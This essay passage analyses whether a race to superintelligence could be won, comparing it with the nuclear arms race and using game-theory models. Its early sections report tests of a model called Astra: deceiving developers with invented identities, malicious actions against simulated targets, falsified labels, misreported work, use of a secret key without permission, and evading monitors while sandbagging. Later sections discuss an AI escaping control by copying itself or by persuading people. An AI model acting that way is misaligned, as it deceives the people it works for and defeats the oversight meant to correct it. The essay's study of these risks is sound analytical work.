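OpenAI's system card for Astra includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some cases it invented identities to deceive software developers, and made honest contributions to their projects so that they would later accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it took malicious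 actions in only 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated. Astra showed some restraint, but that restraint depended heavily on what people had thought to forbid. It was also trying to complete an assigned exercise, which is far from seeking power for a purpose of its own.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the broader picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that will spread through the economy over decades while people remain in control. They argue that a system that took its instructions to absurd extremes would fail at minor tasks, so no business would trust it with important ones. They acknowledge that a system might deceive its testers, but they treat this as an engineering problem and recommend defences, such as monitoring and limited access, that do not depend on the system having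 good aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits commercial products better than it fits development. The agents in the July attack did their damage before any business had decided whether to trust them. But OpenAI's decision not to release its next model is the kind of commercial caution Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### What tests can and cannot establish

That model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. OpenAI will investigate the cause and use the same underlying model for later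 versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

The new model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, in Digital Trends, reports that Jain finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Agency is useful because an agent can find another way when the first one fails, but the same ability is dangerous when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. Companies and governments in a race will want persistent agents, so they have reason to strengthen the trait that makes agents hard to control.

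Test results had been more encouraging for GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI did release. Apollo Research, which checks AI systems for deception, tested a near-final version for three days. In one simulated research task, the model had to label data for a study of AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false labels would do. In some follow-up conversations, though, it repeated its false claims to a person or did not correct them.

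Twenty thousand runs without a failure let us be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.015 per cent, but only in runs of the same kind. Apollo found that Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. It did so in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest level. Since a model may behave better when it recognises a test, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

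A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, if it treats its actions as having no real consequences. The AI Security Institute could not tell how far this explained Astra's simulated attacks. That explanation would not be entirely reassuring anyway, because Anthropic's models had also written that they were in a simulation when they attacked real organisations.

OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret access key and used it to read workplace messages without asking. Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded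 every task in which either model had written this, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This is better evidence that Astra was an improvement, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The monitor did not flag either model for pursuing a broader misaligned plan.

Astra's written reasoning is also less useful to monitors than that of earlier models. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted by the news site Transformer, that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI has mostly seen Astra evade monitors when told to, so the finding is evidence of ability rather than tendency. But a test for bad aims is only informative if the system cannot easily hide them, so Astra is harder to test than earlier models in this respect.

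Developers can use tests to find faults, compare models under the same conditions, and sometimes decide not to release a product. But they cannot infer from a good result that the next model will be as safe. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor within weeks. A superintelligence would differ even more from anything they have tested, and would probably be better at recognising a test. A government has to decide whether to race for one before the system exists, so it cannot use test results to judge whether the system will obey.

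## Could either side have won the nuclear race, and could either win this one?

A government that races to build superintelligence accepts the dangers because it hopes to gain a great deal by winning, or fears what will happen if it loses. How much it could gain or lose depends on whether a decisive strategic advantage, enough to disarm or dominate every rival, is possible. Such an advantage requires much more than superiority. A country with ten times as many nuclear warheads as its rival may still be unable to give the rival orders, because the rival can destroy its cities in return. The stronger country has a decisive advantage only if it can prevent that retaliation, is confident that it can, and acts before the rival catches up.

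### The American monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. If that monopoly were enough to dominate the world, the United States should have been able to do so then. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official size of the arsenal, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures.

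| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

These were also small bombs by later standards. The whole official stockpile of 1950 had an explosive force equal to about 9.5 million tons of TNT, less than two-thirds that of a single hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini four years later.

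American war planners did not know how few atomic bombs the country had. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan to send B-29s from Britain, Italy, India and China to bomb Soviet industry. The planners assumed that many bombs would be ready at once, but the country had nine. They also expected to lose up to 35 per cent of the bombers, and at that rate about three of the nine bombs would not have reached a target.

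In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, asked a committee of six officers what a larger atomic offensive would achieve. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days could kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though the Soviet Union could recover from the industrial damage. They did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose control of its people. They thought most Soviet citizens would see the bombing as proof of official propaganda about foreign powers and become more willing to fight. As Lackey pointed out, citing this report against Russell, the bombing would not stop the Soviet army moving west. The army could also advance into parts of the Middle East and the Far East, although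 shortages, especially of fuel, would gradually weaken it.

The committee reached these conclusions under instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target, which was a generous assumption. Its officers still considered atomic weapons the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and they advised the government to prepare to deliver as many as possible. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, though they regarded the predictions about Soviet morale as no more than informed opinion. American commanders therefore expected atomic bombing to help them win a war, but not to be enough on its own.

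Others besides Russell wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, thought that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and that the United States should attack first. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he is supposed to have said. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in American military thinking after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never strike first. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, openly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government quickly disowned his speech.

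The monopoly did not let the United States control Soviet behaviour either. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but it sustained the city by flying in food and coal. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, argued that without larger conventional forces, the United States would have to respond to each limited Soviet advance with either total war or ineffectual protests. It also acknowledged that the country was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements. The opportunity to do so was already disappearing. According to the intelligence estimates it used, the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954.

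The United States might still have been able to turn its monopoly into control. The official stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, so a government set on exploiting its lead could probably have built more bombs sooner. But it would have had to mobilise a tired country for a war that few people wanted, and to know how much time it had. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place within weeks.

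The country that leads in AI may find its lead just as hard to judge. The United States and Britain confirmed the Soviet test by using aircraft to collect radioactive particles on paper filters. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, points out that nobody will have an equivalent way to detect a rival's first superintelligence. A government might not even be sure it had built one itself.

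### Second-strike forces and the people who doubted them

Most strategists concluded that neither side could win the nuclear race once both had second-strike forces, which could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Even before those forces were mature, the United States had less freedom to act than one might expect from its lead in warheads. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* lists 27,387 American warheads in 1962 and 3,322 Soviet ones, more than eight to one. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, President Kennedy and his advisers still had to consider what would happen if a handful of Soviet weapons reached American cities.

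Missile submarines made the problem much harder for an attacker. Suppose a country keeps 20 of them at sea and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one before it can fire. The enemy's chance of sinking all 20 is only 36 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each submarine, it would have an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one, and a single American submarine of the 1960s carried 16 nuclear missiles.

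Better technology also failed to give either side a lasting advantage. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes how the United States kept seeking security through technical superiority, developing the hydrogen bomb, then smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy. The Soviet Union eventually matched each advance, and Norris concludes that the United States could never sustain or use its superiority.

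In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains the result by comparing a serious conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide who wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can prevail if it cares more about what is at stake. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but as long as some of its nuclear weapons could survive an attack, the United States can hardly risk invading it.

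Governments acted as if it were an open question whether either side could win the nuclear race. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy as a continuous search for superiority, even when the official doctrine was assured destruction. According to *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain important choices that American leaders made about nuclear weapons. One group of political scientists explains these choices by suggesting that superiority was sometimes within reach or useful.

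Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that second-strike forces have often been more fragile than the theory assumes. In 2006 they published a model of a surprise American nuclear attack on Russia. By then, Russian submarines spent little time at sea and Russia's early-warning system had gaps. The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon that could reach the United States. They later argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were making hidden forces everywhere easier to find and destroy.

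Brendan Green makes a similar case about the Cold War itself, arguing that American leaders in the 1970s doubted that the nuclear stalemate would last and competed hard for an advantage, partly by building more accurate missiles. With Austin Long, he found that the United States had become better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than outside experts knew at the time. Soviet leaders worried about whether their forces would survive.

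Matthew Kroenig thinks nuclear superiority can help even a country that cannot escape retaliation. He studied 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. He argues that this side expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and so can accept a greater risk of one. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at a larger set of threats and found that having nuclear weapons did not make a country's demands more successful. With so few nuclear crises to study, it is hard to separate the effect of having more warheads from the effect of caring more about the outcome.

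These scholars are right that calling a decisive nuclear advantage "unattainable" is too simple. Whether a country can retaliate depends on how many submarines it keeps at sea, how well its radars work and how much it spends on both, and Russia became more vulnerable when it neglected these things. But no president has ever been confident enough in a disarming attack to order one. Even a 90 per cent chance of complete success would leave a 10 per cent chance of losing American cities. Neither superpower gained a decisive advantage because both worked continually to preserve their ability to retaliate, and a technology that made that ability much harder to preserve might put such an advantage within reach.

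### Could a lead of a year or two be enough?

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, believes that superintelligence would be such a technology. He argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, 292 coalition troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of about 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

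Aschenbrenner argues that faster research could turn a lead of a year or two into one of decades. He expects superintelligence to work like billions of scientists and engineers who never stop, and to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. Each year would then bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a country two or three years ahead would have the advantage that the coalition had over Iraq. He also expects robots to take over physical work, and thinks economies might then grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, an economy would be almost 14 times as large after a decade.

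He thinks the leader could even defeat a nuclear power. Improved sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers on land. Swarms of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The Modern War Institute suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI might find submarines by combining data from many sensors to detect the tiny changes in water temperature or the swirling wake they leave behind.

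The earlier calculation about 20 submarines treated each one as a separate problem for the attacker. But a sensor that exposed one submarine might expose the others too, in which case the chance of sinking all 20 could be almost as high as the chance of sinking one.

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent for defeating a nuclear power than for defeating an ordinary army, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The part of that war most like a disarming attack was the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Coalition aircraft searched for weeks, and investigators later could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed even one. Sensors are much better now, as Lieber and Press would point out, but an attack on a nuclear state would have to succeed almost perfectly on the first attempt.

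It also matters which country is behind. China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2025 and only a few missile submarines, while the United States had about 3,700 warheads and 14 missile submarines. To dominate the United States by force, China would need an AI capable of disabling that whole arsenal. If the United States led, its task would be easier but still extremely difficult. People who argue for racing because China might otherwise dominate America are therefore assuming that China could accomplish the harder of the two tasks.

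### What countermeasures could do

Fearon does not think superintelligence would let either country escape the nuclear stalemate. The country that had it would need to carry out a disarming first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack, and he considers both very unlikely. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, most of them involving physical equipment that can break, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If it had 1,000 steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, they would all work only 37 per cent of the time. AI might make every step more reliable, but without a real attack to learn from, the country would have no sound way to know whether they were reliable enough.

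The defender would also have many countermeasures, including some that need no advanced AI. It could keep more bombers in the air, build decoys and cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. If AI could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and China could put them in Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. A nearly perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Fearon remarks that states that fail to keep out huge quantities of drugs might also fail to keep out small nuclear devices. A world in which nuclear powers hid bombs in each other's cities would be more dangerous than the present one, but neither power could dominate the other.

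AI could help hide weapons as well as find them. The Modern War Institute suggests that a country could surround its missile submarines with underwater drones that imitate them, or feed false images into its enemy's satellites. It expects decisive leads in this contest to be short-lived and hard to recognise at the time.

The main difficulty with this reply is that, although a country can send more submarines to sea within days or weeks, other countermeasures take much longer. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defences, and Fearon cites Russia's response as evidence that states find ways round such defences. That response included Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead, which was still in development more than 20 years later. If Aschenbrenner is right about the pace of research, a country that took 20 years to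 respond would face weapons two centuries ahead of those it had set out to counter.

Fearon replies to such claims that people who allow superintelligence any power the laws of physics permit can no longer reason about policy. He grants that an AI able to control the minds of a rival's leaders would end the nuclear stalemate, but he thinks a country would then have worse problems than losing its deterrent. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. His argument is about whether one state could use AI to defeat another. On that question, his case is stronger than Aschenbrenner's for the first years of a superintelligence, when its owner would have had little time to build new weapons. Over a longer period, neither of them can know what a superintelligence's research would discover.

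### Factories and spies

The American stockpile grew slowly at first because the uranium and plutonium for each new bomb took a long time to produce. AI has no such delay between invention and mass production, because a developer can copy a trained model in moments and run as many copies as its computer chips allow.

Weapons designed by AI would still need factories, though. Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm would require production lines, trained soldiers and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the Modern War Institute adds that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread. So the country with the best AI might not be the first to use it on a large scale. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in about a decade China added as much electricity capacity as the United States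 has in total. If the United States led in software and China built things faster, neither would have a decisive advantage for long.

Cyberattack is the main exception, because it requires no new factories. An AI that could break into a rival's military computers might do enormous harm within hours of its completion. Fearon concedes that a country able to disable its rival's military networks while protecting its own could gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. He expects cyberattacks to be less effective against nuclear forces, since a state can isolate their control systems from other networks. He also thinks the effects of an attack on communications alone would wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with a physical attack on the weapons.

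Espionage could also shorten a lead. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki, but Soviet industry still needed years to produce the plutonium. A country that stole the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model immediately if it had enough chips. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American companies was so poor that China could easily steal their methods or models, and could then reach superintelligence first if it was willing to take less care.

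This weakens the argument that America must race to stay ahead, because a faster American programme does not increase the lead if China can copy the results. Better security would increase the lead without rushing research any further, and would also help keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Estimates of the actual gap in AI are well below Aschenbrenner's one to three years. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score for each model and measures how long China took to match each American score. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months, but it compared models that anyone can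 download with those that companies keep to themselves. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, but this is not a direct comparison of China with the United States.

Both figures describe the test performance of models that people outside the companies can examine. They don't cover secret models or measure how well a country could turn its AI into military power. A company may have a much better system in its laboratory than the one it sells, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. The number of chips matters too, because if two countries had equally good models, the one that could run ten times as many copies would have an advantage.

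Seven months is a very short lead by the standards of the nuclear age. The American nuclear monopoly lasted seven times as long and did not bring control. But if AI sped up military research as much as Aschenbrenner expects, seven months would bring nearly six years of ordinary progress. He thinks even a few months might be decisive if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly. A seven-month gap is therefore much more worrying if progress suddenly accelerates than if it stays gradual.

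A short lead also leaves little time for the safety work that Aschenbrenner hopes a lead would allow. He suggests that the leader might have to pause for six months at a critical point to make sure it can control its systems. That would use up a lead of only a few months, so he wants a lead of about two years. He also thinks that a close race would make any treaty unstable, because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence within months. Those who favour joint restraint can reply that neither side is likely to get a two-year lead, so both would do better to slow down together.

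### Why a race someone can win is more dangerous

If a decisive advantage is possible, losing the race is much worse. A country could lose the nuclear race and still keep its independence if it had a second-strike capability, but a country whose rival could disarm it would stay independent only as long as the rival allowed. If it then lost its independence, it might never regain it. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could give China that power over the United States has a stronger reason to race than any American had in the later Cold War.

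Chinese leaders can reason in the same way about American power. The belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage makes one side eager to win, but it also gives the other a reason to attack before it loses. Suppose, for illustration, that the government that is behind rates the harm it would suffer from complete domination at 100, and from launching an attack that would stop its rival at 40. If it expects its nuclear forces to protect it whoever wins, the harm from losing the race might be only 20, and attacking would make no sense. If it expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage, the harm from losing would be 100, and attacking would look better once it thought its chance of losing was above 40 per cent.

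The cost of 40 is the doubtful number here. An all-out nuclear war would probably be worse for both countries than domination, which is a strong reason to hold back. A government might be more tempted by sabotage or a limited strike on data centres if it believed its rival would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Kreps and colleagues include Karl Mueller's warning that leaders act on what they believe about AI. The fear that a rival is about to become capable of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike is impossible.

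This reverses the pattern of the 1940s, when some people in the leading country, such as von Neumann, wanted to attack before their lead disappeared. With AI, the country that is behind has more reason to act, because it fears that the lead will become permanent. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" for a time. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is certain, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would then have to trust a country that no longer needed to keep its word, and a Chinese government that foresaw this might prefer to act while it still could. In Goldstein's account of bargaining, humans and AI systems would face the same difficulty.

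What American leaders say can ease or worsen this fear. The Modern War Institute advises officials to be careful about claiming that AI will produce wonder weapons, since such claims could intensify nuclear competition with Russia and China. Trump aimed his slogan about winning AI at an American audience, but if Chinese leaders believe it, they have a reason to stop the United States from winning.

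## What if the AI that wins the race obeys neither side?

A decisive advantage is useful to a country only if its AI does what the country wants. If the first state to build superintelligence loses control of it, that state gains nothing from its lead. Its rival does not win either, because a system that can defeat its makers can probably defeat the country that came second. A race to superintelligence could therefore end with either country winning or with the AI defeating both.

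Rendall and colleagues consider this third outcome the new danger. Earlier arms races could end with one country overtaken or with a war, but either way at least one human government would still be in charge of whatever was left. Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. A superintelligence that escaped human control might take that place instead.

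The worry is mostly that such an AI would harm people as a by-product, for example by consuming resources they need, which it could do without hating anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose hill stands where engineers want to build a hydroelectric dam. They do not expect an off switch to help much, since a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to weak foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. In a world of rival states, such a system would have plenty of people to bargain with.

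They say that an analysis of the race is "drastically incomplete" if it leaves this out, though they don't claim that any of it is bound to happen. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how much including it changes the analysis.

### The arms race as a prisoner's dilemma

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both betrayed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the game to two mathematicians at RAND, the American research organisation, in 1950.

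*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a nuclear version of the prisoner's dilemma. Building a nuclear arsenal costs a country 1 unit. If only one country builds, it takes 2 units from the other. If both build, neither can take anything and each has wasted the unit it spent. In each cell below, the first number is Country A's result and the second is Country B's.

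| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B restrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by restraining. Building is better for A in both cases, and B can reason the same way. So both build and get −1, although both would have gotten 0 if both had restrained. A promise to restrain does not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

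The post quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks AI is worse than this because, for those who fear superintelligence, building it is the same as firing it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with once its rival succeeded. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

### Adding the chance of losing control

Whether Ash is right depends on how much the winner can expect to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race with an obedient AI is worth 10 to a country, losing to a rival's obedient AI is worth −10, and loss of control is worth −90 to both. If both countries build superintelligence, each is equally likely to finish first. The first superintelligence prevents any later one from mattering, so only the winner's system can escape control. If neither country builds it, nothing changes and both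 get 0.

If the winner has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a country that builds alone has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 90, for an average payoff of 5.

| 5 per cent risk | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma. Now raise the risk to 20 per cent and leave everything else alone.

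| 20 per cent risk | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B restrains, A no longer wants to build, because building alone now brings −10 on average. If B builds, A still prefers to build, since −18 is better than −26. Each country wants to do whatever the other does, and both are much better off if both restrain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by cheating on an agreement the other is keeping.

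In this example, the switch happens when the chance of losing control is 10 per cent. The post's general formula for this threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of catastrophe, or 10 ÷ (10 + 90) here. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, so Ash's figure would be about right. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. One reader objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, because a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing would value it enormously. That would push the threshold back towards Ash's figure.

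In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about the structure of the race, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that make a race look attractive, above all that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also make it extremely dangerous.

The Cold War also had a stag hunt, in the decision to fire nuclear weapons rather than the decision to build them. Under mutual assured destruction, a country that expected no attack had every reason not to strike, but one that was sure an attack was coming might do slightly better by striking first and destroying some of the missiles aimed at it. The LessWrong post replies to Ash that if building AI is like firing a weapon, the decision to build it should resemble the decision to fire, and both superpowers avoided firing for forty years.

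This is a good reply, but it leaves out how much trust the arrangement needs. At a 20 per cent risk, Country A does better by restraining only if it thinks B is at least 44 per cent likely to restrain as well. At 12 per cent, just past the threshold between the two games, A would need to be 81 per cent sure. The harm of losing affects how much trust is required, though it doesn't move the threshold. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, A would need to be 62 per cent sure at a 20 per cent risk, up from 44. A government terrified of Chinese domination can therefore accept that joint restraint is best and still reasonably refuse to go first.

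### When should a country hold back even if its rival does not?

In the 20 per cent table, A builds if B builds because building gives A a chance of winning without adding to the danger. The risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent whether B builds alone or both build, since only the winner's system counts.

The assumption that only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe makes racing easier to justify, but it may be wrong. The loser's project might carry on, and its system might also escape and cause a catastrophe. If each project had an independent 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 36 per cent.

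| 20 per cent risk from each project | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −32.4, −32.4 |

Now A does better by restraining itself, whatever B does. Unilateral restraint is the right policy here, although it still leaves A with −26 if B goes ahead. With these numbers, the result holds as long as the loser's project has at least a 56 per cent chance of continuing and being able to cause a catastrophe.

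Haste could have the same effect even if only the winner's system matters. If B would build alone with a 20 per cent risk, but a race with A would make both countries careless and raise the risk above 29 per cent, A should again stay out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rest much of their case against racing on this kind of effect. They present the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and reject it, arguing that racing increases various risks and makes the rival more likely to race.

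So a country whose rival is already racing should ask how much danger its own programme would add, not how dangerous superintelligence is in total. If the programme would add very little, even a frightening total risk gives the country no selfish reason to stop.

### How much safety would racers give up?

In the tables, a country either builds or does not, but real developers can also choose how carefully to build. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later writers on AI races often cite, centres on that choice.

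Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

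The results depend on how much the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, so that the largest possible difference in skill counts for as much as abandoning every precaution, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
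|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

These results come from a very simple model and are not forecasts. The model assumes that a winner with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so it starts with a high level of danger. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size. More enmity makes disaster more likely because a team will accept more risk to stop a rival it hates. More teams usually make it more likely too, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with five teams it wins less often. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field is then more likely to contain a very capable team that can win without neglecting precautions.

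Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams can take more risk when they know more about each other. When everyone's capability is public, the leader lowers its precautions until the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it. With enmity of 1, a leader who is only 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the winner would be more careful on average. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) complicate this result in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In their model, revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, so openness may help or harm. Both models concern information about how good a rival's programme is. Inspectors could instead check whether a rival was keeping a promise to slow down, and the stag hunt suggests that the two sides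 lack this kind of assurance.

Enmity also gives a precise meaning to the Cold War slogan "better dead than red". Someone with an enmity of 1 thinks that being dead and being red are equally bad, so anyone who sincerely believed the slogan would have an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention that case and then set it aside. Even at an enmity of 1, two teams in this example run at least an even chance of disaster.

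### Can a close race be safer than a lopsided one?

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models the race over time. Each country's technical knowledge grows by chance. In every period, a country can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both sides.

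Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that close races are not always the most dangerous. If the rivals are very hostile and the country behind is fairly capable, it will gamble on a risky system because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The danger then falls if it catches up. They compare that country to a runner who is far enough behind to need a short cut and close enough for the short cut to work. If hostility is only moderate, or the country behind is too weak to have a real chance, it tends not to gamble, and the danger rises if it catches up. A gap of several months between two hostile countries of similar ability looks more like the first case.

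Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, both countries always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, it can make sense for the country that is behind to wait. Above 20 per cent, it can also make sense for the leader to wait, at least until its rival catches up. An advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore lead to several reckless attempts that nobody would otherwise have made. Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements always help.

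The same thing can happen in the simpler tables. When the risk falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, two countries that had been restraining each other may start to race, and each country's payoff falls from 0 to −4.5. But if they were already racing, the same reduction in risk raises each payoff from −18 to −4.5. Companies in both countries are already building AI, so it would be odd to oppose safety research on these grounds.

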